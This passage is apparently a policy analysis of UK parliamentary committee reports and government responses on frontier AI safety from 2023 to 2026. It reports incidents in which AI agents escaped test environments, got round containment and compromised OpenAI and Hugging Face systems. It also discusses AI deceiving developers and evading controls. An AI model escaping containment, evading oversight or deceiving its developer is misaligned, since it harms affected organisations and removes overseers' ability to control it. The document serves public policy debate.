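Its clearest example is computer security. AI can find weaknesses in software, but this helps defenders only if they can identify the affected systems and install a fix. A hospital might need months to do that, while an attacker with a similar AI could exploit the weakness the same day. Finding flaws has sped up more than fixing them, so progress in AI can make the hospital less safe even if both sides have the same tools.

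The committee also referred to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. In 2023, the Commons science committee had only predictions of such behaviour. An escape is good evidence that a company's controls were too weak on that occasion, but showing that controls are falling further behind would require comparing how often they fail as models improve.

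AISI later gave the Prime Minister a reason why the gap might widen. In a letter of 29 November, it wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be accelerating development (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If AI cuts the time to build a model from a year to three months, but outside experts still need several weeks to test each one, they have to test four times as many models or let some through untested.

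AISI, which tests AI models for the Government, wrote that it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The committee stated as fact something that AISI regarded as a serious possibility. That possibility is still enough to justify new powers, since Parliament may take years to pass a law and a regulator may need further years to recruit staff.

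### Who decides now

The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. At present, companies make most of the decisions these gaps concern.

| | Gap | Position in the UK in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Developers set their own thresholds |
| 2 | Legal powers of access to models | AISI tests the models that companies give it |
| 3 | Independent verification of safety claims | Companies decide what outsiders may examine |
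| 4 | Controls on training, internal use and containment | Companies follow their own rules |
| 5 | Evidence of safety before release | The developer decides what is enough |
| 6 | Compulsory incident reporting | Companies choose what to disclose |
| 7 | Power to restrict or halt a model | AISI can advise but cannot give orders |
| 8 | Safeguards for irreversible release | A developer can publish a model without permission |
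| 9 | Liability and redress | Developers can pass liability to their customers |
| 10 | Protection for whistleblowers | Staff rely on general employment law |

The committee wanted the state to take over the most important decisions. It wrote that choices about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers and industry.

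Defining the acceptable risks comes first because most of the other remedies need a standard to enforce. Britain has such standards for older dangers. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, regards a one in 10,000 chance of death each year as about the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public. Frontier AI has no equivalent, and agreeing one would be difficult. According to Rough, there is still disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Parliament could still decide how much risk to tolerate, which is a political question, and leave experts to argue about whether a particular model exceeded that limit.

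### Controls before release

AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to new models, so the committee wanted a statutory power to require it. The usefulness of that power would depend on which versions testers could see and for how long. If they saw only the public version, as Clifford had planned in 2023, they would miss the less restricted versions that a company's own staff may use. Two days with a model would be enough to check for known problems but probably not to find new ones.

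Outside testing may not be enough to verify a company's safety claims independently, because the company may control what the testers publish or base its claims on internal records they never see. When Byrne questioned the Prime Minister on 30 November, he complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may have protected legitimate secrets, but readers could not judge that. A public body with a right to see the full text could check on their behalf without publishing it.

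The committee also wanted controls on what happens inside companies, and the escape of OpenAI's agents shows why. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were in internal cybersecurity tests, with safeguards reduced so that testers could see the full danger. They got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as those of Hugging Face. Rules that applied only when a company released a model would not have prevented this. The committee therefore wanted "enforceable containment", so that an outside authority could require adequate isolation before a dangerous test began.

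Such controls will matter more if companies increasingly use AI to develop AI. A model could then do important work for months, and perhaps help design its successor, before any customer saw it. Inspectors would need to know about training and internal use as they happened, which is much more intrusive than examining a finished product.

The next gap the committee identified was the lack of "safety-proof evidence" before release, though a heading in the body of the report used the weaker phrase "pre-release safety evidence". AISI knew of no reliable proof of safety for more powerful systems, so a law that required proof would in effect ban them until researchers could provide it. If the law required only evidence, a company might satisfy it with a long document and tests it had chosen itself. A workable rule would probably lie between the two. It might specify certain tests, require companies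 to report failures as well as successes, and require stronger evidence for more capable models.

### After something goes wrong

According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Onwurah had asked the AI minister in September what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether he thought them adequate. The business committee concluded that reporting should be compulsory. Hugging Face was a separate company from the developer, so it could disclose the incident itself. If an AI system deceives its developer or escapes a test but stays within the developer's own systems, the public may never find out.

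A reporting law would have to define an incident and set a deadline. Airlines report near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are more common and reveal the same weaknesses. For AI, a near miss might be an agent that tried to evade its controls and failed. Companies would report more near misses if reporting did not automatically expose them to punishment, but regulators would still need penalties for companies that hid serious incidents.

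The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to compare what it heard about testing and incident reporting with the protections proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill may cover some of these issues, but cyber law usually focuses on organisations that suffer an attack. If an AI system carried out the attack, the authorities would also need a report from the company whose system it was.

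The committee observed that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe. The company can still release the model. A power to restrict or halt deployment, which the Lords committee had recommended in 2024, would make it possible to stop such a release. This power could be quick and effective for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can withdraw it from every customer at once.

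The power to halt a model in an emergency would be the most damaging one to misuse. Hospitals, banks and software companies might depend on the model by the time a regulator found a problem, and a sudden halt could do considerable harm. A regulator could reduce this risk by restricting only certain abilities or customers at first. The law would also need to set out what evidence justified an emergency order and how quickly a company could appeal.

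The committee treated the release of open-weight models separately because no order can recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that others can retrain these models to remove the built-in safeguards. It also says they enable research, spread access to powerful tools and drive innovation around the world. The paper rejects a simple choice between open and closed, and proposes several tiers of release based on safety. For instance, a developer might give the parameters to vetted researchers before deciding whether to publish them.

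The best safeguards for these models are applied before release. UK AISI researchers judged that two of the most important techniques are selecting training data carefully, to make a model less dangerous, and auditing the model with full access, to measure the danger that remains. A model that has never learned how to make a pathogen is harder to misuse than one that has only learned to refuse. The researchers called their ratings best guesses, so a law that relied on these techniques would need to allow for better ones.

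The committee's last two gaps are in liability rules and whistleblower protection. Better liability rules would give developers a financial reason to be careful, and would help the council or employer that the human rights committee thought had too little protection. But they work poorly for catastrophes, because a small company could not pay for £10 billion of damage and compensation would be impossible after human extinction. Whistleblower protection would support every other remedy by helping to bring out information, though British employment law is unlikely to protect most staff at laboratories in California.

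### Five approaches

The committee did not think closing the gaps one by one would be enough. It proposed five approaches that might all be necessary and asked the Government for a strategy to combine them. It acknowledged that each had limitations on its own. Their weaknesses differ, which is the best argument for using several.

- **Targeted laws** can deal precisely with known risks, such as a lack of incident reports, but may miss new ones.
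- **A statutory duty to prevent harm** would make developers responsible for risks that Parliament had not foreseen. It would be vague until courts or regulators decided what the duty required.
- **A digital rights framework** would provide protections and remedies for individuals. It suits discrimination and privacy better than disasters.
- **Criminal penalties for misuse** may deter someone who wants to use a model for harm. They do little about loss of control, where there may be no criminal.
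- **International cooperation**, including a convention on AI safety, could reach developers outside the UK, but it is slow and needs other governments to agree.

The business committee's duty to prevent harm, which would fall on developers, is the most ambitious of the domestic measures because a company could no longer defend itself by saying that no specific rule forbade what it did. It resembles the human rights committee's duty of due diligence, which would apply to everyone in the supply chain. The proposal for digital rights also overlaps with the earlier report. If ministers accepted both committees' proposals, they would need to decide whether one regulator should handle both unfair recruitment tools and uncontrollable models, or whether the skills required are so different that a separate body should supervise frontier developers.

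Giving AISI the power to issue orders could damage what it does well. The business committee attributed the institute's success to cooperation from companies and access to talent, and wanted to protect both. Companies may speak less freely to an institute that can punish them. One solution would be for AISI to test models and for another body to issue the orders.

### Trust, growth and catastrophe

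The business committee opened its report with a chapter called "The prize and the peril", which argued that managing the risks of AI would help the economy grow. The committee reasoned that Britain would get the full benefits only if AI spread throughout the economy, and that people would not let it spread if they did not trust it. Recent incidents had damaged that trust.

The business committee treated safety as a condition of growth. The human rights committee made the weaker claim that its proposals need not compromise growth where growth could be achieved safely. It quoted a witness who said, "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights."

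Ministers already accepted part of this argument. Narayan had told a committee that the UK would capture the opportunities of AI "only if people adopt it with trust", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The business committee was therefore offering ministers a reason to regulate even if they did not believe a catastrophe was likely.

The committee said AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. These figures use the top of a range from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The bottom of the range would give about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years. The OECD published its estimates a year before the committee proposed its rules, so they cannot show how much those rules would cost or how much trust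 they would create.

The trust argument is stronger for ordinary harms than for catastrophic ones. A hospital manager choosing an AI system wants to know whether its diagnoses are accurate, where patients' data will go and who will pay for mistakes. The human rights committee's rules on disclosure and liability would help answer those questions. Stricter containment at a laboratory in California probably wouldn't affect the manager's decision, even if it did far more to prevent a disaster.

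The two halves of the argument are also in tension. If people cannot manage the risks of frontier AI, then spreading it through hospitals, banks and power networks means a failure could cause harm in more ways. Better rules would have to come before or alongside wider use, and a government that mainly wanted growth would be tempted to let them lag.

The argument is stronger if one serious accident could set the technology back for years. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations. A company that is careless with AI could similarly damage the prospects of every other company that uses it. But preventing a catastrophe does not need an economic justification. If a profitable model had a substantial chance of killing thousands of people, the Government should stop it even if that made the economy smaller.

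### Cost, jurisdiction and open-weight models

Opponents of regulation often argue that it has damaged innovation in Europe. One speaker in a Lords debate in June 2026 agreed, and said that the UK feared impeding growth, but denied that regulation was "antithetical to growth" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The objection applies more strongly to the human rights committee's Bill, which could impose duties on thousands of ordinary employers and public bodies, so the Bill's lighter treatment of low-risk systems matters. Most of the business committee's ten gaps concern the few companies that build frontier models, which can better afford to comply.

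New rules might also create business for British companies that test and certify AI. The committee thought the UK could lead the world in exporting these services. It based this view on two answers from an April hearing. The House of Commons transcript lists Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall as the hearing's first witnesses.

Jurisdiction is a more serious difficulty because, as the committee acknowledged, most of the leading developers are beyond the UK's legal reach. Parliament could make safety evidence, access for testers and incident reports conditions of selling a model in Britain, but it could not easily send inspectors into an American laboratory. An AI system that escaped from such a laboratory could harm people in Britain even if it had never been sold there. Domestic law would therefore regulate the use of AI in the UK much better than the training and internal testing where a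 loss of control might begin.

A foreign company might also respond to strict conditions by withholding its best models from British customers. Other MPs had already argued that recent US restrictions on some AI models, including Anthropic's, showed the risk of relying on allies for critical technology, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. The UK can threaten to close its market, but much of the effect would fall on its own researchers and businesses.

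Open-weight models further weaken that threat, and the committee expected their low cost to speed up adoption around the world. If strict rules delayed closed models in Britain or made them more expensive, some businesses would switch to free models that no regulator could withdraw. If the Government banned companies from using a particular model, most would comply, but the ban would not stop criminals, whose access to it would matter most.

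Because of these problems, the committee looked beyond domestic law. Alongside its report, it published a call for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when the UK will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. This gives the proposal an advantage over agreements among democracies alone, because the two governments with the most influence over frontier developers would both take part in the negotiations.

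The G20 cannot make binding law, however, so its members would have to negotiate a treaty and then ratify it, which means formally agreeing to be bound by it. The UK's record suggests this could be slow. It has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights but not ratified it, and the human rights committee wanted its AI Bill to give that convention full effect. Governments might agree within a year to tell one another about serious incidents, since each would gain from the warnings. Limits on open-weight models would be much harder to agree, because one country that refused could still publish a model for anyone in the world to download.

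## How the Government answered

The Government formally answered three of the committees' reports between November 2023 and January 2025. In that time ministers went from leaving an AI Bill out of their plans to agreeing that the country needed one, but they had not introduced it by October 2026. Their description of the danger changed much more. The white paper of March 2023 called an existential threat improbable. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point".

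### Three formal replies

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the Government's reply to its interim report on 16 November 2023. In *Governance of AI Report*, the law firm Wiggin counted nine recommendations in the interim report. Some were out of date by then. The Bletchley summit had ended two weeks earlier, and the King's Speech of 7 November had not included an AI Bill, the committee's most prominent request.

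The Government did say that it was setting up a central AI risk function, according to *AI Governance Update*, a summary by another law firm, Bristows. This was its response to the committee's twelfth challenge, existential risk, but ministers had already promised something similar in the March white paper.

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, replied to the Lords communications committee on 17 April 2024, about two weeks after the usual deadline. Donelan (2024) accepted much of the committee's case against relying on companies' promises. She wrote that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every jurisdiction", and that the Government would have to watch closely whether companies kept their promises because they were competing so hard to release better models. But she would legislate only "once understanding of risk has matured".

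There was a reasonable case for waiting. Nobody had much experience of testing frontier models in early 2024, and a law that required the wrong tests might have burdened companies without making anyone safer. But Donelan did not say how anyone would recognise a mature understanding, or who would decide, so a minister could have given the same answer every year.

The committee had called voluntary agreements naïve as a long-term solution, but it had also advised against extensive legislation solely for language models. Donelan agreed that such a law would come too early. The committee's advice made it easier for her to postpone the compulsory tests while presenting her policy as broadly the committee's own.

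Donelan answered the 14 recommendations on risk together, mostly by describing teams and programmes, so several got no direct answer. The committee wanted AISI to publish the warning signs of a catastrophe as an immediate priority. Donelan replied that AISI was building the ability to test models for misuse, loss of control and harm to society. Such tests measure what a particular model can do, whereas a warning sign is something officials agree in advance to act on. She did not promise to publish any warning signs, and she did not say whether ministers should have the power to suspend or recall a model.

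Donelan committed to a risk register that would cover catastrophic risks as well as immediate ones such as bias. The committee had set its threshold for catastrophe at 1,000 deaths, but she gave no figure, defining catastrophic risks as those that could have "widespread and extreme impacts". Officials keeping the register might therefore not classify an attack that killed 2,000 people as catastrophic, although it would meet the committee's threshold.

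She reprinted the committee's summary, including its statement that concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated", but neither endorsed nor disputed it. In response to the complaint that policy had tilted too far towards safety, she pointed to the more than £3.5 billion the Government had put into AI since 2014. AISI's £100 million was about 3% of that. The comparison makes her case look slightly stronger than it was, because AISI was less than six months old.

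Donelan was frankest about liability. Officials had found that businesses using AI could be "on the hook" for faults that arose while someone else trained the model, and that existing law made it hard to hold developers to account. The human rights committee reached much the same conclusion more than two years later. Donelan promised an update on new responsibilities for developers by the end of 2024, but her party lost office in July.

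The Lords Communications and Digital Committee published the reply on 2 May (*Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'*, 2024). In her letter to ministers that day, Baroness Stowell called their work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", according to UK Parliament. Donelan wrote again on 16 May, saying in a letter also published by UK Parliament that AISI "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The committee had wanted AISI to decide which models needed compulsory testing, so she was refusing part of its plan, though she did not describe it as a refusal.

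The Government's reply to the Commons science committee's final report came more than seven months later. UK Parliament lists it under 10 January 2025, after an election had changed both the Government and the committee. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) says the new ministers agreed that AI-specific legislation was required and said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the consultation would cover how to define those models.

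The committee had asked the next Government only to stand ready to legislate, and ministers went further than that. But their position was already in their manifesto, so the reply is weak evidence that the committee persuaded them.

The table sets out the main recommendations on severe risk and what ministers wrote, said or did about each.

| Recommendation | Report | Answer | Reason given or action taken |
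|---|---|---|---|
| Address existential risk alongside the other eleven challenges | Commons, 2023 | Accepted | A central team would assess AI risks |
| Invite many countries to the summit | Commons, 2023 | Accepted | The Bletchley Declaration had the support of 28 countries, including China |
| Introduce an AI Bill in the 2023–24 session | Commons, 2023 | Declined | Officials said they had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers |
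| Make safety tests compulsory for the riskiest models | Lords, 2024 | Left open | Binding measures would come once ministers understood the risks better |
| Take powers to suspend or recall a model | Lords, 2024 | Left open | No specific answer |
| Publish the routes to catastrophe and their warning signs | Lords, 2024 | Partly accepted | AISI would test for the main dangers, with no promise on warning signs |
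| Publish a register of AI risks | Lords, 2024 | Partly accepted | Officials were compiling one, with no promise to publish it |
| Review whether some open models are too dangerous to release | Lords, 2024 | Left open | Ministers were consulting developers and wanted to protect useful open-source work |
| Stand ready to legislate | Commons, 2024 | Accepted | The new Government agreed that a law was necessary, after a consultation |
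| List the models AISI has tested and name companies that refuse access | Commons, 2024 | Partly accepted | A minister named three companies that had given access |

Ministers readily accepted requests to study or discuss severe risk, but were slower to accept proposals that would have let them give orders to companies.

### Lord Vallance's speech

The last answer in the table comes from the Lords debate of 21 November 2024, seven weeks before the formal reply to the Commons. The minister who gave it was Lord Vallance, formerly Sir Patrick Vallance, the scientific adviser who had given evidence to MPs in 2023.

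Hansard records that he promised binding requirements for the "handful of companies" building the most advanced models. The law would apply to systems "coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today" and put AISI on a statutory footing. Existing regulators would continue to handle AI in their own sectors. Vallance thought this closer to the American approach than the European one. At the time, an executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the US government. President Trump revoked it two months later.

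On compulsory safety testing, Vallance said the voluntary model was correct because it had made large companies want to work with AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic had joined Google DeepMind in letting AISI test models before release, and that week the institute published a detailed report on its tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Vallance's two positions are hard to reconcile. If companies could still decline a test, it is unclear what the binding requirements would have made them do, since making the institute permanent would not by itself give it power over them. He mentioned the reporting of safety problems as something to consider for the future, so he may have had that in mind. The cooperation of three companies also did little to address the Lords committee's concern about a developer that would not cooperate.

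Stowell did not press him. She had asked him to confirm that any new tests would apply only to the largest and riskiest models, and at the end of the debate she said it was important not to rush to regulation. She also welcomed progress on the risk register and the publication of senior officials' conflicts of interest, both of which her committee had asked for.

When Lord Strasburger and Lord Griffiths raised extinction, Vallance replied that experts "hotly debated" it. He quoted Yann LeCun, a scientist at Meta, who called fears of a threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", and contrasted him with Geoffrey Hinton. He presented Sir Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as holding a balanced position between the two.

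Hassabis is an odd choice of midpoint, since he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. More importantly, Vallance told peers who disagreed but not why, although he had once advised MPs to find that out. He said only that the central risk team would have to consider in the long term whether and when "autonomous harm" might emerge. Unlike the white paper, he gave no view on the probability of an existential threat.

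### The AI Bill, from August 2023 to October 2026

In August 2023, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee requested a bill that would give existing regulators a duty to consider the white paper's principles. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, said in a committee notice that the Government might "need to move with greater urgency", but ministers left the bill out of the King's Speech that November. In January 2025, ministers accepted a different AI Bill.

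In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its response to the white paper consultation. Donelan later summarised its position for the Lords: the most powerful systems might need "highly targeted binding requirements" on their developers, but ministers would not rush. This was a significant change because ministers were now considering rules for the companies that build AI systems. The department also agreed to look for gaps in regulators' powers. Clark, who had asked officials for such an assessment in November, welcomed the decision in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*.

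Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies developing frontier AI. The King's Speech that month said only that the Government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of planned bills included none on AI. Vallance nevertheless spoke of "this AI Bill" in November and promised an extensive consultation. The Government repeated the promise in its January 2025 reply.

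The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly because they wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration. In June it reported that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, now intended to introduce a broader bill in the next session, covering copyright as well as safety.

Adding copyright made the bill harder to finish. Under the previous Government, a working group of AI developers and rights holders had tried and failed to agree a voluntary code. Rules on frontier models would now have to wait until the two industries settled a dispute that had little to do with catastrophic risk. But peers who cared mainly about copyright might have blocked a bill that ignored it.

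The next session opened in 2026, and by October ministers had still not introduced the bill. Three Prime Ministers had held office since the Commons science committee made its request. The committee had warned of a delay until late 2025, but the delay lasted longer.

Ministers' reasons for delaying legislation changed over time. In 2023 they saw no gap in the law. In early 2024 they saw one but did not understand the risks well enough to fill it. Later they wanted to consult, then to align with the US government, then to settle the copyright question. Each reason was defensible at the time, but ministers never stated a condition that would end the delay, so nobody could tell whether they had met it. The Commons science committee had asked the Government to publish such conditions to prevent this problem.

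Another pledge in the same part of Labour's manifesto, to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, did lead to legislation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create such images of adults without consent. The Commons science committee had also supported this offence. This law was much easier to write because the victims already existed, the police could prosecute offenders in Britain, and ministers did not need the goodwill of companies in California.

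### Letters, a refusal and a missed deadline in 2026

Chi Onwurah wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, on 4 September 2026 on behalf of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Among other things, she asked how the attack on Hugging Face affected the UK's safety framework and how confident ministers were in developers' own tests. She wanted answers by 18 September.

Five days after that date, Narayan wrote to the business committee instead, replying to a letter about AI regulation that Liam Byrne had sent on 16 September. Narayan corrected one point, saying that the previous week he had published an article in *The Times*, not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject. He enclosed a copy of the article as an account of the Government's approach.

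He wrote that the safety and security of the British people was the Government's "overriding priority", that ministers were examining how institutions and regulation needed to respond, and that he was keeping all potential interventions under consideration. He did not mention the Hugging Face incident or the promised bill. His letter bears on only one of Onwurah's questions, whether ministers were considering new statutory requirements, and it suggests only that they might be. The Government had said in January 2025 that a law was required, but twenty months later, even after the Hugging Face attack, it was treating a law as one option among several.

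A written answer of 28 September followed the older policy more closely. Lord Goldsmith had asked what the Government was discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligence. Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office, acknowledged that AI's advancing capabilities brought "serious risks" but did not mention superintelligence. He listed AISI's work with its foreign counterparts and said that existing regulators would continue to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". This is the 2023 white paper's approach. It suits a hospital's diagnostic software, but a superintelligent system that escaped during training would do its damage before anyone had put it to use.

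Goldsmith had by then signed a letter asking for much more. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher and chair of the human rights committee, had introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the bill to a similar one in the United States and to growing fear of systems that escape human control.

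Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to ask Burnham to back the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. The human rights committee published its own proposal for a ban on 14 September, so ministers received a bill, a letter and a committee report with much the same message within a week.

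The Government said the bill was not the right approach. That view is defensible, because there is no agreed test for superintelligence, least of all for a system still in training, and a ban in one country might just move the work elsewhere. But the ban would have had some practical effect, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Government's opposition made the bill unlikely to pass, since backbench bills of this kind seldom become law without government support. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November.

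The reply to the human rights committee was due the following day, 14 November, but the Government had not published it by 17 November. Ministers had therefore not yet told the committee whether they accepted its proposals for a wider AI Bill, a single regulator or a ban. The three-day delay was short compared with those of the earlier replies, all of which missed the two-month deadline. The business committee published its report on 18 November, so the reply to the ten gaps it identified is not due until mid-January 2027.

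### Burnham's "dangerous tipping point"

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs. Byrne, Onwurah and Sobel were present, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The first topic was a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) the previous Friday, which had forced officials to take down online benefit services. Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack showed that the attackers had used AI tools. There was no evidence so far that they had taken personal data, and benefit payments were continuing.

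He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and victims may have become better at recognising AI's involvement, so the comparison does not show how fast attacks were increasing. But such a steep rise in one month would be hard to explain by better recognition alone.

Byrne then asked about companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham read from a letter he had received from AISI the day before. The institute was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Burnham told MPs that the prospect had come a lot closer in recent months.

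The Prime Minister's own language was less guarded. In a statement his office issued that afternoon, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". He told the MPs that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He also insisted that he did not want to alarm anyone and expected AI to bring huge benefits within a decade.

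No earlier Prime Minister's answer to a committee had gone as far. Rishi Sunak had told the same committee in 2023 that much could probably be done without legislation. Burnham praised him for founding AISI. A warning in the institute's letter, quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026), undermines the policy of waiting for better evidence. AISI wrote that proof that AI had begun to accelerate sharply "may only become available once it is already under way". Donelan had made legislation depend on a mature understanding of the risk. If AISI is right, a government that follows her rule could learn too late that it should have legislated.

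Burnham proposed four principles, or "guardrails", for an international agreement. Byrne told him that they echoed the business committee's report, and they do make many of the same points. But the committee wanted Parliament to write its remedies into law, and nothing the Prime Minister's Office announced that day would have placed a new legal duty on developers of frontier models.

| Burnham's principle | Closest request from the business committee | What the Government announced |
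|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | A power to restrict or halt a model | AISI would publish details of proposed international standards |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Compulsory incident reporting | A request to companies to be transparent |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Legal powers of access and independent verification | An offer of AISI's help with evaluations |
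| AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Stronger safeguards before an irreversible release | £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services |

The third principle could go further than existing practice, because Burnham suggested placing the independent experts inside the companies, where they might see unreleased models that AISI's outside tests can miss. The fourth, keeping the most capable models from bad actors, would mean not publishing their weights, though Burnham did not say this explicitly when he presented it.

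The only legislation mentioned in the statement from the Prime Minister's Office was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend those rules to data centres and IT suppliers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Bill would help with the kind of harm the DWP had just experienced, but it did not yet cover government services. Ministers planned an amendment committing them to review whether it should.

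Burnham changed how the Government handles AI. He set up a Cabinet committee on it, which he would chair, and two days before the hearing he questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their research. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the four principles, Burnham told him that people in the industry had said intervention was needed and that even they were becoming worried. That did not settle the question, because a company that wants governments to intervene may still resist the particular intervention they choose.

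Burnham's main plan was for the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027. This takes up the second request in the September letter from MPs and peers, for an international agreement, but not the ban. His central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, still comes close to the ban, because a government that took the principle seriously would have to stop the development of any system that nobody could control.

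A compact would depend heavily on the US government. ABC News contrasted Burnham's warning with President Trump's emphasis on winning the race against China, and quoted a September post in which Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By November, Trump had softened and spoke of "joint guardrails" after meeting President Xi, but he gave no details. The timetable is also long for the danger Burnham described, because if AI development is accelerating, companies could release several generations of models before the leaders meet in Manchester.

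Companies acted sooner than governments. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten principles for responsible development by 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted the principles after King Charles invited the participants to Dumfries House in Scotland. Like the companies' promises at Bletchley in 2023, the principles are pledges, and breaking them is not an offence.

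## How far the committees' methods and forecasts can be trusted

Some of the claims about AI that committees and their witnesses made between 2023 and 2025 can already be checked against events. The rest cannot be checked for years, and how much weight they deserve depends partly on how the committees gathered their evidence.

### Who gives evidence

Anyone can write to a committee, but its members decide whom to question, so the witnesses are not a random sample of expert opinion. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee lists 20 of its 41 oral witnesses as having sent no written evidence. Someone on the committee or its staff had to think of inviting these 20, who include Russell and Blunsom, the two scientists the committee quoted by name on whether AI could cause extinction.

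Cohen probably reached the Commons science committee by another route, the joint written submission he and Osborne had sent it. Without that submission, MPs might never have heard anyone explain how AI could kill everyone. Four of the six hearings before the interim report covered the use of AI in medicine, education, the creative industries and policing, and these included 15 of the 24 witnesses. This was a reasonable plan for an inquiry into AI in general, but it left little time for systems that did not yet exist.

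The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also received a submission from a group that included three members of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The committee cited the group on what a foundation model is and on how the UK could act as a bridge between regulatory systems, but not in its passage on existential risk.

Committees often put witnesses who disagree on the same panel, as the Lords did with Russell and Blunsom and the human rights committee did with Yampolskiy and Mollick. This lets members compare their answers directly. But a panel with one alarmed witness and one sceptic makes opinion look evenly divided, however many researchers share the alarm.

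In 2023, members of the Lords and Commons committees had to judge the most capable models without questioning OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies building them. OpenAI sent the Lords written evidence but no witness. The Commons interim report lists 103 submissions, none of them from OpenAI. Neither committee lists evidence from Anthropic.

Advisers and members can have ties to the organisations that give evidence. Michael Wooldridge, the Lords committee's specialist adviser, sat on the scientific advisory board of Mind Foundry, which warned the committee against "ill-conceived and strict regulation". He was also a research director at the Alan Turing Institute, whose chief executive was a witness. One member, Lord Kamall, was on the advisory board of the Startup Coalition, which also sent evidence.

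The committee published all these interests. It added that Wooldridge had mainly given technical advice, and had agreed with the institute not to disclose information about the inquiry or try to influence policy on its main topics. Nothing in the report suggests that the ties changed a conclusion. In a field this small, a committee that excluded everyone with an interest would lose much of the available expertise. The greater danger is that an adviser and many witnesses share assumptions that no one involved thinks to question.

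### What the questions invite

In its call for evidence, the Lords committee asked how large language models would develop "over the next three years" and what the greatest opportunities and risks would be in that period. It did not ask about later dangers. Russell offered a longer view anyway, but someone who answered only the committee's questions could have feared a disaster in 2035 without mentioning it. The committee's finding that existential risk was remote within three years therefore partly reflects the question it chose.

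Questions that ask for several things at once can produce unclear answers. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights transcript of 17 December 2025, Lord Murray asked Yampolskiy and Mollick what effects AI would have over ten years, how certain they were, and whether it was useful to concentrate on unknown risks. Yampolskiy gave a figure of 90% in the middle of his reply, but it was unclear what the figure referred to. Lord Murray then asked how to stop superintelligence, when it would have been better to ask what the 90% meant.

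Members' questions and reactions are also poor evidence of what they believe. Sir Desmond Swayne, who asked for a score out of ten, had read only the introduction of the book that prompted his question. He then asked whether people should be "stocking up and building a bunker". When Yampolskiy said that companies could not control what they were developing, Baroness Lawrence replied, "That is scary stuff." She may have accepted his argument or just been reacting to an alarming claim.

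Six members attended the hearing with Yampolskiy, and ten attended the meeting the following September at which the committee agreed its report. At least four of those ten had therefore not questioned him in person, although the report proposed a ban close to the one he wanted.

### Agreement without a vote

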